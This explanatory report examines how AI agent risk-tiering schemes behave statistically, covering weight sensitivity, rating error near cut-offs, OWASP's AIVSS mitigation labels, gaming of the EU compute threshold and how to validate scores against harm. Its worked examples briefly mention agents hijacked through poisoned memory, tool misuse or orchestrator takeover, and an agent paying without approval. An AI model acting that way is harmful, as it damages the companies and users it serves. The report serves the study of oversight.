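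Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) draws many sets of weights at random, recalculates the results for each set, and reports how often each result occurs. Corrente and colleagues used it to compare innovation in European countries, with a formula that allows for interactions between indicators. Their experts from universities, industry and government compared pairs of indicators instead of stating exact weights. The method gives the probability that a country takes each rank and the probability that it ranks above each other country.

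For agents, the equivalent is the share of weightings that put an agent in each tier. The table gives these shares for the three invented agents, assuming that every set of six non-negative weights that add up to 1 is equally likely. The agents are simple enough that the shares can be calculated exactly, without random draws.

| Agent | Tier with equal weights | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
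|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent X | 2 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Sandboxed planner Y | 3 | 4% | 34% | 48% | 14% |
| Agent Z | 2 | 37% | 45% | 17% | 2% |

Each of the three stays in its tier in fewer than half of the weightings. X scores higher than Y in 44% of them, so for anyone with no view about the weights, either order is about equally likely.

Most people have some view on the weights, and many of these weightings are absurd, such as those that put nearly everything on memory. If a company's experts agree only that each of the three leak factors deserves at least as much weight as planning, memory or learning, X scores higher than Y in more than 99.9% of the remaining weightings. X also rises to tier 3 or 4 in all of them except the equal weighting that the scheme uses.

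The range of weights an analyst tests can also determine the result. If $a$ can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, AG-03 is in the top tier half the time. If it ranges only from 0.4 to 0.8, the share is 75%. If it ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, none of the 17 agents changes tier, and the bank could report that its scheme is perfectly stable. A reported share means little unless the analyst also publishes the range and the reasons for choosing it.

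A high share also doesn't show that the tier is right. In the invented scheme, an agent that scores 1 on all six factors stays in tier 2 in every draw, but only because its scores are all the same and so give 0.33 whatever the weights are. This agent can read some private data, is exposed to some untrusted content and has a limited way to send information out, which may be enough for a leak.

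## What happens to agents near a cut-off?

An agent with 18 points on Wang and colleagues' Agency-Risk Index is "semi-agentic", and an agent with 19 is "highly capable". They differ by one level on one of the twelve criteria, but the second agent gets closer supervision, the same as an agent with 27 points. Near a cut-off, a small difference in score can greatly change an agent's obligations, so its tier can depend on a rating mistake or on a team's wish to avoid a review.

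### How often does rating error change the tier?

Suppose an agent would score $d$ points away from the nearest cut-off if assessors applied the rubric perfectly. Real assessments scatter around that ideal score. If the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$, the probability that an assessment puts the agent on the wrong side of the cut-off is

$$P(\text{wrong side}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

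where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An agent exactly on the cut-off has a 50% chance of landing on either side.

An agent one point from a cut-off on Wang and colleagues' 36-point index has a $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31%, chance of scoring on the wrong side if the error has a standard deviation of two points. The table shows the chance for other distances and error sizes, ignoring the rounding of scores to whole points.

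| Distance from cut-off | Error of 1 point | Error of 2 points | Error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| 2 points | 2% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 points | 0.1% | 7% | 16% |
| 4 points | under 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

The assumed two-point error is not extreme. It would result if assessors rated one criterion in three a level too high or too low, at random. Some adjacent levels are easy to tell apart, such as memory that lasts for one session and memory that persists, but others are not. On environmental responsiveness, level 2 is "dynamic behavioral adjustment to changing conditions" and level 3 is "adaptive responses to novel environments with context inference". Two careful assessors could easily disagree about which one fits.

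If agents' ideal scores were spread evenly across the 36 points, an error of two points would put about 13% of them in the wrong tier. Halving the error would halve that share. A company can estimate its own error by having two assessors rate the same agents independently, because the differences between their totals should have a standard deviation of about $1.4s$. This comparison won't reveal a bias that both assessors share. If everyone rates half the criteria one level too low, each agent loses six points, which is two-thirds of the width of a tier.

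### One level on one factor

All ten of OWASP's worked examples for AIVSS 0.8 fall in the High or Critical band. The formula adds an uplift for the agent's properties to the flaw's CVSS score, so one can calculate from OWASP's published inputs how many rating levels would have to change to move each example into another band. The table keeps OWASP's threat multiplier of 0.97 and mitigation multiplier of 1.

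| Worked example | CVSS score | Factor sum | AIVSS score | Smallest change that moves it to another band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change of goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) | One level down: 6.7 (Medium) |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) | One level up: 9.1 (Critical) |
| Water treatment | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) | Two levels down: 8.9 (High) |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 (Critical) | Three levels down: 8.9 (High) |
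| Chain of failing agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 (Critical) | Three levels down: 8.9 (High) |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) | Four levels up: 9.2 (Critical) |
| Retained credentials | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 (Critical) | Thirteen levels down: 8.9 (High) |
| Tool misuse, orchestrator takeover, poisoned library | 9.3 or 9.4 | 6.5 to 9.5 | 9.7 to 10.0 (Critical) | None, because the CVSS score is already Critical |

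Most of the examples are fairly stable, but the first two change band if an assessor reads one line of the rubric differently. In the first, OWASP gives a full rating for self-modification because the agent updates its own goal. Under the rubric, a full rating is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets a partial rating, and a partial rating here would make the flaw Medium.

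In the poisoned memory example, OWASP gives a partial rating for non-determinism, which requires strict guardrails under the rubric. But the agent leaks internal company data. An assessor who doubted its guardrails would give a full rating, which would make the flaw Critical.

OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a band, so 7.0 and 8.9 count as equivalent. But it tells them to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, changing one factor by one level moves the score by 0.38 points, nearly the whole of that difference.

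### One label that outweighs ten ratings

The mitigation label has a much bigger effect than any factor rating. A strong label limits every flaw to Medium, and a partial one keeps every flaw out of Critical. The last column shows the results of applying each multiplier to OWASP's ten examples.

| Mitigation label | Multiplier | Highest possible score | OWASP's ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 1.00 | 10.0 | 7 Critical, 3 High |
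| Partial | 0.83 | 8.3 | 8 High, 2 Medium |
| Strong | 0.67 | 6.7 | 10 Medium |

In the tool misuse example, an attacker gets an agent to infect a company's internal systems, and the flaw scores 9.9. Lowering all ten factor ratings to zero would still leave the score at 9.4, which is Critical. Changing the mitigation label to strong would lower the score to 6.6.

Assessors have an incentive to keep an agent's score below the cut-off, because a higher risk classification means more review before release. OWASP expects developers to help identify how each risk arises and how well the system mitigates it. This is sensible because they know the system best, but they also have a launch date to meet. Developers who sincerely believe in their safeguards will argue for the better label, and those who want to avoid a review will know which input to change.

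OWASP's default of weak mitigation only partly protects against generous labels. Safeguards that nobody has validated under realistic conditions can count as partial mitigation, and a partial label is enough to take any flaw out of Critical. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell a mild flaw from a severe one with a generous label. OWASP's document contains no evidence that assessors abuse this, but an organisation using the formula should at least have someone outside the development team set the label.

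### Does the risk jump where the tier does?

Some cut-offs are administrative. A speed limit of 50 is useful because drivers and police need a definite number, but driving at 51 is barely more dangerous than driving at 49. Other cut-offs mark a jump in the risk itself, which happens when a capability becomes good enough for a task or a permission gives an agent the last thing it needs to cause harm.

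OWASP chose its severity bands for administrative reasons. It took them from CVSS "for cross-framework consistency", although it warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues divide their index's scale into equal quarters, which is a similarly convenient choice.

If points on the index track risk at all, agents with 18 and 19 points are about equally risky. Confusing them at an administrative cut-off therefore loses a company little safety, though it may create extra paperwork. At a real threshold, the same mistake could leave an agent that can do serious damage with the controls meant for one that can't.

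A simple model shows why equal quarters can miss a real threshold. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the agent completes all ten of its steps. If the agent completes each step independently with probability $p$, it completes the attack with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
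| 0.95 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

If a company measured $p$ and put its cut-offs at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the lowest three tiers would all contain agents that almost always fail. The top tier would contain both agents with a 6% chance of success and agents that always succeed. For other tasks, the success rate jumps at a different value of $p$. An agent that can retry a failed step needs less skill, and a shorter attack is easier to finish. One set of cut-offs on a general capability score can't match all of these thresholds.

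Changes in permissions can raise risk even more sharply. When agent Z gains an outbound channel, a leak becomes possible, but the agent stays in the same tier. Caputo and colleagues recommend first modeling how changes in a system lead to harm, then using that model to set the thresholds.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Safety managers met many of these problems earlier with risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). One cause is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

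*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the reason geometrically. If risk is frequency times severity, hazards with equal risk lie on a curve. The cells of a matrix have straight edges, so they cannot follow the curve exactly, and some hazards always end up on the wrong side of a cell boundary.

Misranking is worst when severity tends to fall as frequency rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example of this, which uses a matrix with two rows and two columns. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales has a risk (frequency times severity) of 0.14, but it is rated low because both scores are below the boundary. A hazard with a severity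 of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09, but it is rated medium because its severity is above the boundary. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium is less risky than every hazard rated low, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the matrix.

Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the criticism on estimates for twelve infections that Canadian patients might get from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which should make misranking likely. The matrix did compress the range, since it grouped risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the low category, but it correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. The researchers could produce misranking only by adding invented hazards that followed the same pattern, and they concluded that the problem had limited practical importance in this case. They recommended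 using risk matrices to inform decisions, but not as the main basis for them.

Additive scores have the same geometric problem, since a cut-off on a sum is also a straight line. Suppose risk is the product of two factors, each scored from 0 to 1. Agents scoring (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both total 1, but their risks are 0 and 0.25. If the cut-off is 1, small changes in these scores can put the first agent above it and the riskier second agent below.

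Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that everything in the top category should be riskier than everything in the bottom one. For the risk of leaks, the invented six-factor scheme fails even this test. An agent that scores 2 for private data and 1 each for untrusted content and an outbound channel has 4 points and is in tier 1, although it may be able to leak something. An agent with no outbound channel and full scores on everything else has 15 points and is in tier 4, although it can't leak anything. The tier 4 agent might be dangerous in other ways, but its leak factors wouldn't show that.

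### Gaming the EU's compute threshold

A well-known regulatory cut-off for AI applies to models, not agents, and uses a single measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic a computer does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists the extra duties for providers of models above the cut-off, who must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

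*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques developers could use to give a model frontier capabilities without crossing the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computing power when the model runs. The threshold, still in force in September 2026, doesn't count computing power used to run a model. Erben and colleagues add that there is no standard way to measure training compute across different designs. They warn that each definition creates an incentive to comply technically while getting around the rule's purpose.

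If developers were deliberately avoiding the cut-off, models should cluster just below it, which economists call bunching. The research group Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Six of them have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × $10^{25}$, so their developers apparently didn't reduce compute slightly to stay below the cut-off. But this is weak evidence against gaming, because providers' duties only began to apply in August 2025.

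The data are worse below the threshold, where Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes belong but can't confidently place. When it infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model it puts at 0.9 × $10^{25}$ could easily be at 0.4 or 2.0. These estimates are too coarse to show whether models bunch just below the threshold. Even a clear cluster would have an innocent explanation, since developers are learning to train sophisticated models with less compute, according to the law firm Cravath (2026).

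The cut-off also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ so that regulators can concentrate on a manageable number of frontier models, and they suggest reviewing it twice a year. However, more efficient training lets the same compute produce a more capable model, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

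The Act allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the cut-off as posing systemic risk, and a provider above it can submit evidence that its model doesn't, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A tiering scheme for agents probably needs exceptions even more, because its scores are easier to game. Cutting a training run short usually makes the model worse, but changing a 2 to a 1 on a form leaves the agent just as capable, and the company deploying the agent often does the scoring itself.

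### Buffers, rounding up and reassessment

The misclassification formula gives a size for the safety buffers that Caputo and colleagues recommend. The buffer has to be $1.645s$ to keep the chance of wrongly placing an agent below a cut-off to 5% or less. If the error $s$ is two points on Wang and colleagues' index, the buffer is 3.3 points, so any agent with 15 or more points would go into the tier that normally begins above 18.

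The buffer wrongly puts more agents in the higher tier. An agent with an ideal score of 16 would have about a 74% chance of going there. Obligations also still change suddenly, now at 15 points, and a team can game that cut-off just as before.

A company could instead send borderline agents to a person who examines the full profile. This is a better use of a buffer because the reviewer can check whether a real threshold is nearby. But a review zone of 3.3 points on each side of all three cut-offs would cover 55% of the index. If the scoring error were one point, the zone could be narrower and would cover 27%. Clearer rubrics and better-trained assessors could reduce the error, so they are worth paying for before the company sets up a review process.

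When rounding up under uncertainty, an assessor who can't decide between two levels for a single rating records the higher one, which rewards teams for documenting their agents properly. OWASP's default values similarly assume weak mitigations and an available exploit. But if an assessor is unsure about four of Wang and colleagues' twelve criteria, rounding up can add four points to the total, and adding a buffer as well allows for the same uncertainty twice. Too much caution also puts so many agents in the upper tiers that those tiers no longer help anyone set priorities.

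Separate cut-offs for entering and leaving a tier make agents less likely to move back and forth, much as a thermostat avoids constant switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Suppose an agent enters the "highly capable" tier with more than 18 points but leaves it only with 14 or fewer. With a single cut-off at 18, an agent whose ideal score is 18 has a 50% chance of being on either side at each assessment. With the separate exit cut-off and a standard error of two points, the same agent, once in the higher tier, has only about a 2% chance of leaving it at each reassessment.

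This makes it harder to escape controls by asking for another assessment, but it also means that an agent that enters the higher tier will probably stay there. An agent with an ideal score of 17 has a 31% chance of entering that tier at any one assessment and a 77% chance of doing so at least once in four. That may be acceptable where the harm would be severe, but teams will learn to avoid unnecessary assessments.

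Reassessment therefore can't depend on a team volunteering for it. OWASP requires a new assessment after material changes, such as a new tool, model, memory store or external connection, and after significant changes in the threats. It also recommends regular reviews. Caputo and colleagues add that a model can become more dangerous after release without retraining, for instance if someone finds a new way to bypass its safeguards or builds better software around it.

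An agent's recorded behavior can also trigger a reassessment. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Similarly, a company could reassess an agent if it finds in the logs that the agent did something its ratings rule out, such as making a payment without the approval that its autonomy rating assumes.

Triggering a reassessment only helps if the new assessment can detect the change. Under OWASP's rules, Agent Z's new outbound channel should prompt a reassessment, but an assessor who applied the six-factor scheme correctly would still leave Z in tier 2.

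## How well do additive scores predict harm?

In education and psychiatry, simple totals of rough scores have often predicted outcomes better than expert judgement, sometimes even when nobody tried to optimize the weights. This is the best argument for scoring AI agents the same way, because a total can fail the formal conditions for adding and still rank most of the dangerous agents near the top. But researchers in those fields could compare the totals with what happened later.

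### Equal weights against an admissions committee

The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected much of this evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A proper linear model, in Dawes's terms, is a weighted sum with weights fitted to data to predict a known outcome as closely as possible. In an improper one, the weights are set more crudely, for example by making them all equal.

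One study used sums to predict how professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students a few years after admission. Each sum combined a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous university, all taken from the student's application.

| Method of prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Weights fitted to some students and tested on others | 0.38 |
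| Random positive weights (average of 10,000 sets) | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the students, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.56. But other studies found the same pattern. In one, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 others from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for an equally weighted sum of the same measures.

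Dawes explains this by saying that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using their coded features did. An agent scheme divides the work the same way, with assessors rating the factors and a formula combining the ratings.

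Equal weights predict best when data are scarce or noisy. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per factor before they predict new cases better than equal ones. The twelve criteria of Wang and colleagues' Agency-Risk Index would therefore require 180 to 240 agents with known outcomes. With plenty of data, fitted weights can predict better. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients with eleven test scores each, predictions from fitted weights had a correlation of 0.46 with outcomes in new cases, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

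Dawes also requires that a higher score on each factor predict a higher outcome, whatever the other scores are. Agent factors mostly meet a weaker condition, that a higher score never predicts less harm. For example, an outbound channel never makes a leak less likely, but it makes no difference if the agent has nothing confidential to send.

Dawes recommends improper models even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know whether each factor raises or lowers it. That would cover most schemes for scoring agents. But the recommendation rests on cases where someone did measure the outcome, and it suits ranking better than tiering. When critics complained that correlations ignore the consequences of mistakes, Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A department with ten places needs the best ten applicants, so a good ranking is enough. Tiering requires an absolute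 judgment, because a dangerous agent needs strict controls even if the company's other agents are worse.

A sum can predict harm better than the experts and still miss many of the most harmful agents. If scores and harm both follow bell curves, then with the sum's correlation of 0.48, about 57% of the most harmful tenth of agents would be in the top quarter of scores, and the other 43% would be missed. With the committee's correlation of 0.19, about 36% would be in the top quarter.

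### Why do rough weights work?

Rough weights work when the factors rise and fall together. Wilks proved in 1938 that, with enough positively correlated factors, almost any set of positive weights gives nearly the same predictions. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) wrote that most people building a prediction model would readily accept the conditions.

Two factors are enough to see the effect. Suppose one assessor gives factor $Y$ twice the weight of factor $X$, and another does the reverse. If both factors have the same variance and a correlation of $r$, the correlation between the two assessors' totals is

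$$\text{corr}(X+2Y,\ 2X+Y)=\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

| Correlation between the factors | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

Dawes gives the correlation of 0.80 between the assessors' totals when the factors are uncorrelated, and the other rows follow from the formula. When the factors have a correlation of 0.8, the assessors' disagreement about the weights has little effect on their totals, though it could still change the tier of an agent close to a cut-off. When the factors have a correlation of −0.8, the totals are uncorrelated.

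The effect is stronger with more factors. Suppose one total weights ten factors equally, and another puts half the weight on one factor and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The two totals have a correlation of 0.97 if every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.73, and 0.60 if the factors are uncorrelated.

Wainer argues that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the factors are uncorrelated. His theorem assumes that all the variables have the same variance and that the true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. He concludes that replacing every weight with 0.5 loses less than $k/96$ of the outcome's variance for $k$ factors, but his proof contains an error. The average squared error for one weight is the variance of an even spread over a range of 0.5, which is $0.5^2/12 = 1/48$, so the expected loss is $k/48$. For three factors, that is about 6% instead of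 3%, which is still small.

But Wainer's range excludes weights near zero, and he advises dropping factors with such weights. That is hard to do in agent schemes, because different factors matter for different harms. For a simple leak of private data, planning, memory and learning don't matter, which leaves three relevant factors in the invented six-factor scheme. If all six factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the full total and the total of the three relevant factors is $\sqrt{3/6}$, or 0.71. The full total then accounts for only half of the variation in the relevant total.

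### When the true rule isn't a sum

A sum can also do well when the factors interact. In an experiment that Dawes cites, people learned to judge the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters calculated the true value as $ij + jk + ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the values of the three features. Every term is a product, yet an equally weighted sum of the features correlated at 0.97 with the true values, compared with an average of 0.84 for the people's own judgements.

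This suggests that interactions alone don't disqualify a sum. However, the ellipse formula produces a high value when two features are high, even if the third is zero. A leak requires all of its conditions, so the product $ijk$ represents it better. The table compares the two rules for factors scored from 0 to 3, with every combination of scores equally likely.

| True rule | Factors in the sum | Correlation |
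|---|---|---|
| $ij + jk + ik$ | The three in the rule | 0.94 |
| $ijk$ | The three in the rule | 0.78 |
| $ijk$ | The three in the rule and three irrelevant ones | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.78 would be excellent compared with those in Dawes's admissions study. Most of the remaining error comes from adding factors that are irrelevant to the harm being predicted, which suggests that a separate sum for each kind of harm would predict much better than a single sum for all of them.

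### A hospital score with a veto

Hospitals in Britain use an additive score to spot patients who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2012, gives points for how far each of a patient's vital signs is from normal. For example, a breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute gets 0, and a rate of 8 or less, or 25 or more, gets 3. Nurses call a doctor if the total reaches 5. They also call one if any single sign scores 3, even if the total is below 5.

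In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores…*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested whether the veto was worth having. They used 942,887 sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth in 2010 and 2011. The outcome was death, cardiac arrest or an unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours. To stop the sickest patients from dominating the results, they drew one set of observations at random from each stay and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

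| Total score | Any single sign at 3? | Odds of a bad outcome (total of 5 = 1.00) | Do the college's rules call for a doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Either | 1.00 | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | 0.54 | Yes |
| 4 | No | 0.41 | No |
| 3 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | No | 0.20 | No |

Each extra point on the total roughly doubled the risk. A single extreme sign raised it only slightly for the same total, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The college's rules send a doctor to patients with a total of 3 from one extreme sign but not to patients with a total of 4 from several milder ones, although the second group was at higher risk. (That difference wasn't significant either.)

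The veto would also have created a lot of work. Calls to doctors would have risen from 220 to 307 a day, while the number of bad outcomes that staff had warning of would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls for each additional patient detected, compared with about 74 calls per patient under the total alone. Over the 488 days of the study, though, the veto would have detected about 44 more patients.

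The comparison has limitations. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and they may have been quicker to treat patients with one obviously abnormal sign, which would have made the extreme scores look less dangerous. The data come from a single hospital trust. Several of the researchers had helped develop the score that NEWS is based on, and some held shares in the company whose software collected the data.

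Jarvis and colleagues think a score of 3 is too mild to trigger a veto and suggest setting more extreme limits for each vital sign. Low temperature was already an exception, since patients at 35°C or below had a higher risk of cardiac arrest than those with a total score of 5.

The same team also found support for crude points in *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015). They simplified 36 published scores by reducing the points for each sign. The binary version of NEWS predicted bad outcomes better than every other score except standard NEWS, though it might have increased staff workload.

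NEWS had two advantages that agent scores lack. Its developers started from a score designed to separate patients who would die within 24 hours from those who wouldn't, so the points had already been tested against a real outcome. Also, a failing body tends to disturb several vital signs at once, which makes them reflective measures, or symptoms of one underlying condition. Whether agent scores can rely on something similar depends partly on whether AI abilities are correlated.

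### Do AI abilities go together?

AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, largely agree on how models rank. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale of general capability. The index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

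Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern on a leaderboard captured in July 2026. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The two results aren't independent, since both use scores from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis.

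Tests of robots' skills also partly measure general ability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) attributes roughly half of the agreement between physical AI benchmarks to general model capability.

Benchmark scores correlate partly because models improve over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations across long periods. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. A company choosing between this month's models will therefore find that their ranking varies more from task to task than the headline correlations suggest.

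It is also unclear whether one factor is enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second, borderline component that roughly corresponds to being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A single score could therefore miss differences that matter for agents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, states that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do.

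Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Four of the benchmarks measured paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. These four didn't form a separate factor, but three factors still predicted them modestly better than one did. When Zhu used decision trees instead of linear models, one factor predicted them better than three.

The general factor may be weakening as models specialise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculates that its share of the variation peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a decline. Zhu's much larger 2026 sample still has a dominant factor.

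### Permissions don't come with ability

The general factor supports adding up test scores for the model inside an agent. If a company wants one number for how capable that model is, the exact weights probably won't matter much. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the whole agent, because the company sets the agent's permissions separately.

If mail agent X and agent Z ran on the same model, their benchmark scores would be identical, but only X could leak documents. If a company runs all its agents on one model, model ability can't explain any of the difference in risk between them.

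Permissions could still be correlated with one another. A company might give its most trusted agents more of everything, and a sum would then predict harm fairly well. But if it blocks outbound channels on the agents that read confidential files, those two factors will be negatively correlated, and the choice of weights matters most in that case.

Liu and colleagues' ARC framework gives invented but detailed profiles of seven types of agent, each rated from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The average correlation between two dimensions, calculated from those ratings, is 0.44, well below the 0.79 that Zhu found between benchmarks. The correlation between data sensitivity and data egress paths, two of the conditions for a leak, is only 0.06. Seven invented profiles can't establish what real agents are like, so published data on real agents' permissions would help, but the profiles give no reason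 to assume that these permissions rise together.

### What have tests of agent schemes measured?

Wang and colleagues tested *MI9*, the supervision system that uses the Agency-Risk Index, on 1,033 scenarios from industries such as finance and pharmaceuticals. *MI9* detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools.

Those figures measure whether the system detected rule-breaking in a log. Wang and colleagues don't compare harm across tiers, so the figures can't show whether agents with higher index scores cause more harm. A system could have an excellent detection rate even if its index assigned tiers at random.

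The scenarios are also synthetic. Versions of Google's Gemini model wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results. Wang and colleagues chose this set-up so that they could test rare failures under controlled conditions, which is reasonable, and they say that tests on live systems must follow. Even their example of the index at work seems to be only illustrative. A customer support agent that starts rewriting refund policies gets an index of 0.71, but no whole number of points out of 36 gives that result. (25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72.)

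Liu and colleagues don't test their tiers against incidents either. They describe their seven profiles as illustrative and name subjective scoring as a main limitation, because people may interpret the rubric differently.

One of their own profiles shows how easily that can happen. Their commerce agent makes purchases and payments, yet they score it 1 for action authority, the level for read-only or advisory agents. The rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Another assessor could well choose 3, and under ARC's rules that change alone would move the agent from the middle tier to the top one.

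The nearest evidence on how often assessors disagree comes from CVSS, the system for rating software flaws that AIVSS builds on. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who answered some of its questions inconsistently even for very common kinds of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. The survey covered an earlier version of CVSS than AIVSS uses, so the exact figure may differ for AIVSS. But many CVSS questions are narrower than those in agent rubrics. For example, it is usually easier to determine whether an attacker needs a password than whether an agent shows "context inference".

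### How to test an agent score

A proper test would start with agreement. Several assessors would rate the same agents independently, without seeing one another's answers, and some would rate them again a few months later. The share of agents that end up in the same tier is a natural measure, but it flatters schemes that put nearly everything in one tier. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

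Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two assessors agree on 80% of agents, and each puts 70% of agents in tier 2 and 10% in each of the other three tiers. They would agree on $0.7^2 + 3\times0.1^2 = 52\%$ of agents by chance, so kappa is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58.

The next step is to check whether the scores predict harm. Researchers would have to define in advance what counts as an incident, record how severe each one was, and count incidents relative to how much each agent does, because an agent that sends 10,000 emails a day has more chances to leak something than one that sends ten.

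Serious incidents may be too rare for a single company to learn much from. Suppose 2% of tier 2 agents and 4% of tier 3 agents have an incident each year. A study would need about 1,100 agents in each tier to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A company with 200 agents would have to pool its records with other companies, which would only work if they all applied the rubric the same way.

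The controls also distort the comparison. If strict controls work, agents in the top tier may have no more incidents than the rest, and a good score will look useless. Closer monitoring can have the opposite effect by uncovering incidents that would go unnoticed in a lower tier. The Portsmouth study partly avoided this problem because it compared patients with totals of 3, 4 and 5, and the hospital required staff to call a doctor only at 6 or more. A company could do something similar by scoring its agents for several months before using the scores to change any controls, provided it kept its existing safeguards.

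Researchers could get answers sooner by simulating attacks. They could build copies of an agent with different permissions, run the same attacks on each copy in a closed environment, and record which ones leak data or make unauthorised payments. This would test whether the score predicts what happens in an attack, though it wouldn't measure how often criminals attack.

The score should also have to predict harm better than simpler methods. In one study that Dawes reviews, bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and correctly classified 74% as solvent or heading for bankruptcy. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. An agent score with ten or twelve factors might likewise do no better than a single question, such as whether the agent can send data out or spend money without approval.

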